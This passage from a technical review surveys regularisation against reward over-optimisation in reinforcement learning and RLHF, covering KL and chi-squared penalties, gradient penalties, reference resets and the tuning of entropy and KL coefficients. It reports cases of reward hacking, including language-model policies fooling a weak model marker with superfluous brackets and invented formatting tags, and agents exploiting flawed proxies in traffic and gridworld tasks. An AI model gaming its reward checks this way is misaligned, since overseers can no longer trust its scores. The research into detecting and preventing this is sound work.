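The method relies on asking humans for help. An earlier theorem guarantees that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare, but there can still be many of them. For example, a probability that falls like 1/t^0.4 is consistent with the theorem and produces about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. The exact method is also impossible to compute, and nobody has a good approximation for large language models, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments on it.

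Readers on LessWrong also objected, in the thread on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, that imitation stops being a guide when people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. One commenter pointed out that people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps towards it, so judgements of outcomes may provide guidance where examples of behaviour cannot. Cohen and colleagues partly concede this, and expect their method to allow performance somewhat above human level but below the best that an unrestricted agent could reach.

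### When the reference policy is too certain

The reference policy can also fail by being too confident. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found this in simulated robots whose reference policy was learned from a few expert demonstrations. In each state, a neural network predicted the mean and variance of a normal distribution over actions. Away from the demonstrated states, where the network had the least data, the predicted variance shrank towards zero.

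If two normal distributions have the same variance σ², their KL divergence is the squared difference in means divided by 2σ². With means 0.1 apart, the divergence is 0.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 5 nats at 0.001. The gradient that pulls the new policy towards the reference also grows tenfold. When the reference policy's variance is lowest in states where its actions are mostly guesses, the penalty pushes the robot hardest to copy those guesses.

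Rudner and colleagues took a reference policy that reached 60 per cent of the best performance, kept its means fixed and changed only its variance. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and the gradients exploded and learning slowed or collapsed. A lower limit on the variance did not solve the problem, because the reference needs to be less certain in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones.

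They solved this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. On a task in which a robot hand opens a door, they gave every reference policy the same means and varied only the method for estimating the variance. The robot succeeded nearly every time with the Gaussian process and at most 20 per cent of the time with neural-network methods. The Gaussian process slowed training only modestly for small sets of demonstrations. Each round of training on HalfCheetah took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 data points, but 47 seconds with 15,000.

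The rewards in these tasks were sound, so the penalty was obstructing good behaviour. Rudner and colleagues therefore loosen the constraint in unfamiliar states so that the robot can explore, whereas Cohen and colleagues propose tightening it there because they expect the agent to exploit a bad reward.

### Whether training finds such policies

Kwa and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues prove that certain low-KL policies exist, but not that training will reach them. An ideal optimiser with a large enough KL budget would earn at least as much proxy reward as the policy in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, but real training learns from samples and takes small steps. In the power-law example with t = 10,000, the reference policy produces a favoured answer once in 100 million attempts, so a training run might never sample one. However, the silent teacher example shows that training can find a low-KL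 exploit when the first steps towards it already increase the proxy reward.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, compared the theoretical optimum with actual training in a setting small enough to calculate every probability. A tiny transformer answered 64 multiplication problems, and the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. In the KL-regularised optimum, answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds from the reference policy, so the wrong answers' share of the probability on accepted answers should stay at its initial 12.8 per cent. In plain policy-gradient training, the share fell to 2.5 per cent when every problem had a different accepted wrong answer. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0 per cent, which is within the margin of error of no change, but at a higher learning rate it rose by about 60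 percentage points.

This happens because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Training on a problem where an answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on other problems too, and training on one where it is rejected makes it less likely. The formula for the optimum omits this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a similar gap between the theoretical optimum and the result of training in RLHF. If engineers train to the optimum k times, resetting the reference policy to the current policy before each round, each round multiplies an answer's weight by exp(r/β), which gives exp(kr/β) overall. A single run with a KL penalty of β/k has the same optimum. In the experiments, both procedures reached roughly the same proxy reward, but resetting gave a significantly higher true reward.

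A KL penalty can therefore do better or worse in practice than theorems about optimal policies suggest. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained with PPO on an ordinary reward model performed much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty became unnecessary only when the researchers fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic about unfamiliar answers.

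## Regularisers other than the standard KL penalty

A KL penalty increases only slightly when a policy makes a very rare action common. It also compares policies action by action, so it can stay small even when the states the agent visits change greatly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a penalty that addresses both weaknesses, derived from an assumption about how good the proxy is.

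### A proxy that is reliable for familiar behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy with some ordinary behaviour in mind. For instance, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow because, among human drivers, high speeds go with short journey times. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, where r now denotes a positive correlation rather than a reward. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. A learned reward model meets the definition if it is accurate on the reference policy's behaviour. If its mean squared error there is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε.

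By their definition, *reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Over-optimisation can start well before reward hacking does. In the three-answer example, the true reward starts to fall once β drops below about 0.8, but reward hacking begins only below about 0.47.

### A lower bound on the true reward

Let G_true be the new policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy, divided by the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy. Let G_proxy be the same quantity for the proxy. The main theorem is

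G_true ≥ (1/r) [ G_proxy − √(1 − r²) √χ² ].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures,

χ² = E[ η(s,a)/η_ref(s,a) − 1 ],

averaged over the states and actions that the new policy visits.

The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward. The second is the largest part of that gain that could be due to errors in the proxy, which grows with the distance from the reference policy and is zero if the proxy is perfect. The bound cannot exceed √χ² multiplied by (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, so a worse proxy lowers this limit despite the factor 1/r in the bound. The multiplier is 0.33 for r = 0.6 and 0.72 for r = 0.95.

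To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have a mean of zero and a variance of one under the reference policy. The proxy minus r times the true reward then has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to the new one changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So G_proxy exceeds r times G_true by at most √(1 − r²) √χ², and rearranging gives the bound.

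Maximising the bound means maximising the expected proxy reward minus λ√χ², with

λ = σ √(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. A correlation of 0.6 gives λ = 0.8σ, and a correlation of 0.95 gives 0.31σ. Engineers can measure σ by running the reference policy. To estimate r, they need trustworthy judgements of the true reward on a sample of the same behaviour.

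If the bound is positive, the new policy is guaranteed to beat the reference policy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1 there are problems in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. The theorem also excludes policies that do anything the reference policy never does. It is therefore a more reliable way to prevent reward hacking than to improve on the reference policy.

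### Why χ² is harsher on rare behaviour

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the two policies, while the χ² divergence averages the ratio minus one. When an action becomes 100 times as likely, the logarithm of the ratio is 4.6, while the ratio minus one is 99. In the power-law example, the policy change that exploited heavy-tailed errors has a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats and a χ² divergence of about 100.

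This makes a large difference in the three-answer example. There, r is 0.68 and σ is 0.49, so the formula gives λ = 0.36. The best policy under the χ² penalty gives the correct answer A 93 per cent of the time and the harmful answer C 7 per cent of the time, and it never gives the evasion B. Its expected true reward is 0.78, while no KL penalty gives more than 0.43.

The KL-regularised optimum multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its score, so a penalty weak enough to remove B makes C common. Under the χ² penalty, the multiplier rises only linearly above a cut-off, and is about 3.1 for A and 7.5 for C. Even if an engineer wrongly assumed a correlation of 0.95, the true reward would be 0.53. The example favours χ² because the harmful answer is rare under the reference policy and the correct one is fairly common.

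### Penalising visited states instead of actions

Suppose the reference policy has a 1 per cent chance at each step of making a mistake that it can't undo, and a new policy has a 2 per cent chance. The KL divergence between their action distributions is only 0.004 nats per step, but the average time before the mistake falls from 100 steps to 50.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that, for a broad class of divergences between action distributions, no penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward, however strong it is. For any such penalty, there is a problem where some policy improves the penalised proxy objective and still does worse than the reference policy. In their simulation of glucose control, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the reference policy, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside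 the healthy range.

For language models, the distinction mostly disappears. The two kinds of divergence are equal if the whole answer is treated as a single action. If each token is an action, their KL versions are also equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The two may differ for a model that uses tools or talks to people over many turns, because it can reach the same situation in different ways.

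An occupancy measure is hard to compute directly, so the training algorithm estimates the ratio with a *discriminator*, a second network that learns to tell the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The algorithm then lowers the reward wherever the ratio is high. This method adds a network to train and requires fresh samples from the reference policy in every round. The researchers also limited the size of the correction because training crashed without a limit.

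### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks with a known flaw in the proxy:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is short journey times. An agent that maximises speed parks on the slip road, so that motorway traffic flows freely while the cars behind it wait indefinitely.
- In pandemic control, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
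- In glucose control, the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In a small gridworld, the agent waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.
- In RLHF, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion supplies the gold reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. Each penalised result uses the best coefficient tested, which the researchers needed the true reward to identify.

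| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no regularisation | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | as for actions | 6.86 |
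| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | as for actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

In glucose control, penalising actions prevented a disastrous result but did not improve on the reference policy. Penalising visited states as well as actions brought the result close to that of training on the true reward. Switching from KL to χ² helped very little there, but it made a large difference in the gridworld. In pandemic control, a KL penalty on states alone achieved the best score, −10.24. These results support penalising visited states more consistently than they support using χ².

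In RLHF, the main advantage of χ² regularisation was reliability. Models trained with it beat the reference policy at every tested coefficient from 0.0008 to 0.08, while those trained with the KL penalty did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained models with the reference policy, the median win rates were similar, at 52.8 per cent for χ² and 51.5 per cent for KL. But the worst of five χ² runs won 52.0 per cent of comparisons, whereas one KL run won only 11.9 per cent.

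The formula for λ was a rough guide at best. In traffic, glucose and the gridworld, the best χ² coefficient for states and actions was about 0.2σ, which the formula gives only when the correlation is 0.98. A formula that protects against the worst case will often be stricter than necessary. More worryingly, a coefficient of σ in glucose control gave −113.3, well below the reference policy. If the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward, exact optimisation at that strength cannot do worse than the reference policy, so the loss must come from errors in the discriminator or the training.

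### Stronger guarantees and their assumptions

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) also argued for χ² on theoretical grounds in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, applying it to learning from preferences with an algorithm similar to DPO. Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as primarily theoretical. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, credit it with guarantees that KL regularisation cannot give.

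*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* sharpens the bound by finding the worst reward among all those with the assumed correlation. In the notation above, the worst-case gain is

r G_proxy − √(1 − r²) √( χ² − G_proxy² ).

Subtracting G_proxy² removes the part of the policy's movement that the proxy gain already explains. For the KL-regularised policy at β = 1 in the three-answer example, the earlier bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.107, and the sharper bound guarantees at least 0.143, which is the actual gain. Maximising the sharper bound gives a true reward of 0.81 instead of 0.78.

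The algorithm based on this bound had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, which is unsurprising because it maximises worst-case return. It was also competitive on the true reward. A more useful finding is that the original algorithm updated its discriminator too few times, and its policy still visited states that the reference policy never reached. Training the discriminator for longer reduced those visits and improved the worst-case return even without the new objective, but it required more computation.

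A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and journey time. Engineers can use it to see which weights would do the most damage, but its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features that had been left out. Both versions still need a value for r.

Training against the worst-case reward can be too cautious, and Wang and colleagues found that it did worse than plain PPO. They instead consider every reward within a chosen distance of the proxy, measure how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that reward, and minimise the largest shortfall. In the worst case, the whole error falls on one answer, typically one that scores well but that the policy rarely gives, so the algorithm adds a bonus for such answers. A χ² penalty would tend to suppress these answers if they were also rare under the reference policy.

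This method used no explicit KL penalty, and its gold reward also peaked higher than GRPO's. Engineers must choose how much reward error to allow for. If they allow for very large errors, the optimal policy becomes uniform, and a language model with a uniform policy outputs gibberish.

### Steering training towards flatter regions

All of these methods restrict the policy or change its objective to allow for errors in the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead let the policy move freely but discourage it from converging to sharp maxima of the proxy reward, where a small change in the model's weights would greatly change the reward.

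The argument for penalising the squared length of the gradient is that it favours flat maxima, where small changes to the weights have little effect. Under some smoothness assumptions, a flat maximum in the weights also means that similar answers get similar proxy scores. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, a proxy whose scores jump between them must be wrong. Suppose two nearly identical answers differ by at most 0.5 in true reward but by 2 on the proxy. Under the usual model of preferences, people would choose the better one at most 62 per cent of the time, while the proxy predicts 88 per cent.

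To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update so that the gradient shrinks. On one set of mathematics problems, the extra calculation raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but this added little to the total time because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. The method needs only a coefficient for the gradient penalty, not a reference policy or an estimate of the proxy's correlation with the true reward.

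The next table shows results for Qwen2.5 models. The first three columns give win rates against reference answers on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. The last two give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training in which either a program or a small language model marked the answers.

| Training | RLHF, 0.5B | RLHF, 1.5B | RLHF, 3B | GSM8K, program, 1.5B | GSM8K, model as marker, 1.5B |
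|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The last column shows the clearest case of reward hacking. The marker was given the correct answers, but it was a 1.5B-parameter model and easy to confuse. In runs with a 0.5B-parameter policy, unregularised models fooled it with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient grew when the hacking began, as the theory predicts.

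The gradient penalty also helped when a program checked the answers. On MATH, accuracy rose from 46.3 per cent to 57.6 per cent with the penalty and to 54.8 per cent without it. After the first 250 updates, the unregularised model kept improving slightly on the easiest questions while getting worse on the hardest.

The comparison with KL is less certain on mathematics than in RLHF, because Ackermann and colleagues tuned both penalties for the RLHF runs but reused conservative values from those runs on mathematics without further tuning. The win rates measure agreement with GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences rather than people's, because GPT-4.1 Nano both judged the responses and supplied the comparisons that trained the reward model.

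The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas text is discrete. It also needs a measure of distance between answers. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so it is not clear that similar answers have similar true rewards. The penalty may also steer training towards a region that is flat but wrong, which a reward model that steadily favours longer answers could plausibly create. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this in their experiments, but they warn that the gradient's size would then be a misleading sign of safety.

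### Why resetting the reference beat a weaker penalty

The same idea may explain why resetting the reference policy works better than lowering β, even though both have the same theoretical optimum. Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference every 200 updates while training models to summarise Reddit posts. With a gold reward model as the judge, resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent and of Qwen2.5 0.5B from 54.1 to 70.2 per cent. Qwen2.5 1.5B, which already won 82.5 per cent of comparisons, did not benefit.

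After each reset, the gradient jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own answers, so the next round started where the proxy was more reliable. No fixed β without resets matched this result. Lowering β in steps, so that each stage had the same theoretical optimum as the corresponding reset, helped but did not match the resets.

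These comparisons make it unlikely that resets work only by weakening the penalty. They do not establish that flatness is the cause, because a reset, unlike a lower β, also holds the policy near the good region it has just found. Ackermann and colleagues mention this effect. Using resets does not require knowing the true reward, but it takes many more updates, since each round must continue after the proxy reward has stopped rising.

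### Over-optimisation while a robot plans

A system can over-optimise a learned reward without reinforcement learning, by searching for high-scoring actions at run time. Bakshi and Bose studied this in simulated robots. At each step, their planner takes the next 20 actions that a *cloned policy*, trained to imitate existing behaviour, would choose, and generates 256 noisy versions of this plan. It simulates each version, scores it with a reward model, and averages the versions with weights proportional to exp(score/λ). The robot carries out the first action of the averaged plan before replanning.

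The weights have the same form as the optimal KL-regularised policy, with the temperature λ in place of β and the noisy plans as the reference. Lowering the temperature makes the planner optimise the score harder, and as λ approaches zero it picks the plan with the highest score. Bakshi and Bose used the true simulator for planning in their main experiments, so its physics was always correct. The table shows average returns for two walking robots and for a robot arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate.

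| Planner | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search, learned reward | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Calibrated search, learned reward | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

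Hard search against a learned reward did worse than the cloned policy on all of these tasks. On Hopper, part of the shortfall came from the planner's 20-step horizon, which led the robot to fall even when the planner used the true reward. But on another task, opening a window, search improved the return with every set of labels tested.

The reward model trained on human labels did worst, although it agreed with 97 per cent of the held-out comparisons, more than any other model. Hard search with this model never opened the drawer in 20 runs, probably because the person could not choose between the two options in 55 of the 300 training pairs. When the researchers ordered all the pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs, and it did equally well after they removed 55 pairs at random. When they instead removed the 55 pairs the person could not rank, it never succeeded.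 Those close pairs carry information about small differences, which a planner needs to choose between similar plans.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore a poor safety check. One drawer model was 88 per cent accurate on them, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the plans the planner was choosing between. This correlation is Laidlaw and colleagues' r, measured on the planner's own proposals.

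Bakshi and Bose derive a stopping rule from the same inequality as the bound on true reward. Let σ_e be the standard deviation of the reward model's error across the proposed plans. The planner can guarantee only its gain in score minus σ_e√χ². If σ_e is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no search can guarantee a positive gain. Otherwise, the best guarantee comes from weights that increase linearly with the score, at the temperature where λ√χ² equals σ_e.

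Picking the best of 256 plans makes √χ² about 16. If the scores are normally distributed, the best plan scores only about three standard deviations above average, so a gain is guaranteed only if σ_e is less than a fifth of the scores' standard deviation.

To estimate σ_e, someone ranks the two proposals in each of 100 pairs generated by the planner, and the planner compares these rankings with the reward model's. If they agree on 70 per cent of pairs, the estimated correlation is 0.59 and σ_e is about 0.81 times the spread of the scores. If they agree on only half, the planner doesn't search. The table's calibrated results use rankings by true return, which a real robot would not have. On the drawer and plate tasks, the rule limited the damage from search and every calibrated run succeeded, but the cloned policy alone still had a higher return.

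Human calibration depended on who ranked the pairs, because someone who shares the reward model's mistakes can't reveal them by ranking more pairs. When the person whose labels had trained the reward model also ranked the 100 pairs, the robot opened the drawer in five of ten runs. It succeeded in all ten with another person's rankings, and also with the first person's rankings after a statistical correction for ties.

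Changing the shape of the penalty mattered less in these experiments than the theory might suggest. At the same KL divergence, χ² weights and exponential weights gave similar true returns, so χ² helped mainly by keeping the divergence smaller. Collecting new labels helped more than changing the penalty. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on the planner's own trajectories, which raised the drawer return under hard search from 504 to 834. When they also trained five reward models and subtracted the standard deviation of their scores from the mean, the return reached 975, which is above the cloned policy's 898 and about the same as with 2,000 labels collected in advance.

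## How the strength of regularisation is chosen

The KL coefficient β, like the entropy coefficient α, means little without the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by a number c turns the KL-regularised objective into

c E[r] − β D(π ‖ π_ref) = c ( E[r] − (β/c) D(π ‖ π_ref) ).

Multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, so multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the regularisation coefficient β by ten. A coefficient copied from another project may therefore be far too strong or far too weak if the rewards there are on a different scale.

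### Putting the rewards on a common scale

Ziegler and colleagues shifted and scaled their reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the reference policy's answers, which gives the KL coefficient β a definite meaning. At β = 0.1, which they used for summaries of news articles, the best policy multiplies the odds of an answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for each standard deviation of extra reward. If the scores were normally distributed, this policy would be 1/(2β²) = 50 nats from the reference policy. At β = 0.03, which they used for Reddit posts, it would be about 560 nats away. With coefficients this small, the length of training may limit how far the policy moves as much as the penalty does.

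GRPO rescales rewards by dividing them by their standard deviation within each group of answers. If a program marks 16 answers to a question as right or wrong, and half are right, a right answer's advantage is 2 higher than a wrong one's. On a harder question where only one answer is right, the gap is 4.1. The same β or α is therefore about half as strong, relative to the reward, on the harder question.

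When all the answers in a group receive the same reward, the reward term vanishes and only the regularisers remain. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed such groups from each batch because keeping them would increase the relative weight of the entropy and KL terms and could make training unstable.

### Automatic temperature tuning in SAC

The simplest way to choose the entropy coefficient α is to try several fixed values. According to *Meta-SAC* (Wang and Ni, 2020), the original SAC used 0.2 for Ant, Hopper and Walker2d but 0.05 for Humanoid. Too large a value keeps the policy almost uniform, and too small a value lets it settle early on a poor solution. The best value also changes as the policy improves, so engineers sometimes start with a high α and lower it during training, as Ahmed and colleagues did in their gridworld. Engineers who do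 this have to choose a schedule instead of a single number.

Haarnoja and colleagues replaced the fixed coefficient with a constraint. Their algorithm maximises the return subject to the policy's average entropy H staying at or above a target H̄, and α becomes the price of meeting that constraint. In simplified form, the update is

α ← α − κ ( H − H̄ ),

where κ is a small step size. When entropy is above the target, α falls, and when entropy is below it, α rises. The constraint applies to the average over states, so the policy can still be precise where one action is clearly best and random where several are equally good.

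This rule solves the problem of scale. If the rewards become ten times larger, α also becomes ten times larger, and the policy ends up the same. Haarnoja and colleagues tested the automatic version on a set of standard simulated robots and found that it worked well on every task without separate tuning.

But someone still has to choose the target entropy. The usual choice is minus the number of action dimensions, which gives −3 for Hopper, −6 for HalfCheetah and −17 for Humanoid. This is −1 nat per dimension, the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval of length 0.37. If actions range from −1 to 1, the policy therefore spreads over roughly a fifth of the range on average. Wang and Ni point out that the rule has no known derivation and may not suit every task.

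The target also depends on the units of the action. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) gives the example of a single action between −0.005 and 0.005. A uniform policy has the largest entropy possible over this range, log 0.01, or about −4.6 nats, so no policy can reach a target of −1, and α grows without limit. The paper sets the target relative to the largest entropy the action space allows. This removes the dependence on units, but an engineer must still decide how random the policy should be.

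The starting value of α also matters. Yu and colleagues note that the official SAC code starts α at 1.0 with a learning rate of 0.0003. If each update lowered log α by 0.0003, α would need about 10,000 updates to fall to 0.05. In their walking task, the entropy reward took much longer than that to fade, and by then the robot had learned to do the splits. A lower starting value reduces this distortion but also reduces early exploration.

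SAC usually keeps its target entropy constant, so the policy must remain equally random on average even after it has learned the task. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* lowers the target during training, which again requires a schedule.

### Tuning α for return instead of entropy

An entropy target takes no account of how well the agent is doing. Wang and Ni's Meta-SAC instead adjusts α in the direction that should raise the return:

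1. The algorithm updates the policy with the current α. The new policy's weights depend on α, so it is possible to calculate how a slightly different α would have changed them.
2. It removes the randomness from the new policy, as engineers usually do when they evaluate a robot, and uses the critic to estimate the value of the resulting actions in the states where episodes begin.
3. It calculates how this estimate depends on α and moves α a small step in the direction that increases it.

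Meta-SAC used the same settings on every task, including a learning rate of 0.0003 and an upper limit of 1 on α. Over five seeds, its final return on Humanoid was 10 per cent higher than that of the other algorithms tested. On the other three robots, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, it did about as well as SAC with an entropy target and slightly worse than SAC with α tuned separately for each task.

On these tasks, Meta-SAC's α fell almost to zero late in training, while SAC's soon levelled off. Wang and Ni suggest that a high α early in training helps the robot explore, and a low α later lets it use what it has learned. As evidence, they trained SAC on Humanoid with fixed values from 0.05 down to about 0.001, and the smaller values did worse. These results support the need for entropy early in training but do not test a gradual reduction.

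Meta-SAC also relies on the soft critic, whose estimates include future entropy. The plain critic would match the goal better, but it gave clearly worse results on Ant and Walker2d. In a task where the agent can collect entropy by not finishing, the soft critic could distort the tuning of α just as it distorts the policy. Since the critic learns from the training reward, Meta-SAC cannot detect errors in that reward.

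### Entropy targets for reasoning models

He et al. adapted the entropy target to Skywork-OR1, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters trained on mathematics and programming problems. After each training step, their algorithm compares the average entropy of the sampled answers with a target of 0.2 nats. It raises the entropy bonus's running coefficient by 0.005 if entropy is too low and lowers it by the same amount if entropy is too high. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target, so the rule sets a floor and is not designed to push entropy above it.

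They introduced the rule after fixed coefficients had failed. In tests on a 7B mathematics model that had already completed one stage of training, they tried five values:

| Fixed α | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Fell towards zero |
| 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 | Eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, sooner for larger α |

In an earlier experiment, by contrast, a coefficient of 0.005 had prevented entropy collapse and given better test results than 0.001. With α = 0.001 and only the training data changed, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another. This supports Verma's conclusion that no constant coefficient works.

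The adaptive rule's step of 0.005 is as large as one of the fixed coefficients that made the model collapse, but it is safer here because the rule switches the bonus off as soon as entropy rises above 0.2.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports a smaller difference between constant and adaptive coefficients. A constant coefficient caused entropy to rise sharply in the middle of training, and the model began to repeat its reasoning. An adaptive coefficient prevented this and produced shorter answers, but test scores were similar. The method calculates entropy over a restricted set of tokens, which may explain why the constant coefficient did less harm than in He and colleagues' tests.

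He and colleagues applied the adaptive rule to a run that made four updates on each batch of answers, a setting in which entropy had collapsed quickly. The rule prevented the collapse and improved the test results, but entropy remained unstable. Like Huang and colleagues, they suspect the cause is a bonus that covers the whole vocabulary, and they recommend the rule only for one or two updates per batch.

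Adaptive entropy control may be unnecessary with a single update per batch. A 7B run with no entropy control and no KL penalty averaged 57.7 per cent on two AIME competitions and LiveCodeBench after 2,700 steps. The released 7B model, trained with adaptive control, averaged 57.5 per cent. The two runs differed in other ways, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that the number of updates per batch can matter as much as the entropy coefficient.

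Changing the clipping limits also requires tuning. In the run with four updates per batch, raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.25 or 1.265 prevented collapse and improved the results. DAPO's recommended 1.28 made entropy rise sharply without improving the results.

### Searching for β and controlling the KL divergence

Engineers usually choose β by training several models with different values and comparing them. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched starting values of β between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded any run whose final KL divergence exceeded 20, because such runs had tended to exploit the reward with repetitive text. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the coefficient to plot reward-model score against KL divergence on held-out prompts. Such a plot shows how much the proxy reward rises with each nat of KL divergence, but not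 at what point the proxy stops being reliable.

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

β ← β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

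Suppose the target is 10 nats, the current divergence is 15 and β is 0.1. The raw error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent to 0.102. If the divergence were 11 nats, the error would be 0.1 and β would rise to 0.101. Because of the limit, β needs at least 35 updates to double. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 10 nats for cheerful continuations of a story and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones.

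Such slow adjustment can cause trouble when the policy moves quickly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO started with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and an adaptive controller, but the reward began to drop partway through the run. The paper attributes this to the policy moving so far from its starting point that the KL term grew to dominate the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward, but at a much higher divergence.

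A KL target, like an entropy target, does not depend on the reward's scale. In the three-answer problem, a budget of 0.25 nats selects the same policy as β = 0.8, and it would select that policy even if every reward were ten times larger. But the budget also does not depend on the proxy's quality. If the reward model were perfect, the same 0.25 nats would limit the true reward to about 0.64, while an unrestricted policy would reach 1.

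Engineers can enforce a fixed budget strictly, as Cohen and colleagues did, or approximately with a controller. Either way they must choose the size of the budget, and the fitted over-optimisation curves suggest that a size that worked for one reward model is weak evidence of what will work for the next.

The way a program calculates the penalty can also change its strength. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) examines the common practice of limiting each answer's log-ratio to a range from −τ to τ. This keeps a few extreme answers from destabilising training, but it also caps the penalty on any answer at βτ, which weakens the penalty on the answers that have moved furthest from the reference policy. With τ = 5, an answer that has become e²⁰ times as likely receives the same penalty as one that has become e⁵ times as likely.

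### Training without a KL penalty

Many researchers who train with verifiable rewards set β to zero. Cui and colleagues did so in their study of entropy collapse, and Jin and colleagues did so in their baseline for programming problems. After a direct comparison, He and colleagues also set it to zero for all the released Skywork-OR1 models.

They first trained a 7B model with β = 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint both with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the policy's divergence from the original model quickly fell almost to zero, and its score on AIME 2024 stopped improving much. Penalising divergence from an old reference policy can therefore limit further progress in a model that has already improved well beyond it. The comparison included only one non-zero coefficient and left the reference unchanged, so it does not show whether a weaker penalty or an updated reference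 would have done as well as no penalty. Ackermann and colleagues found resetting the reference useful in this kind of situation in RLHF.

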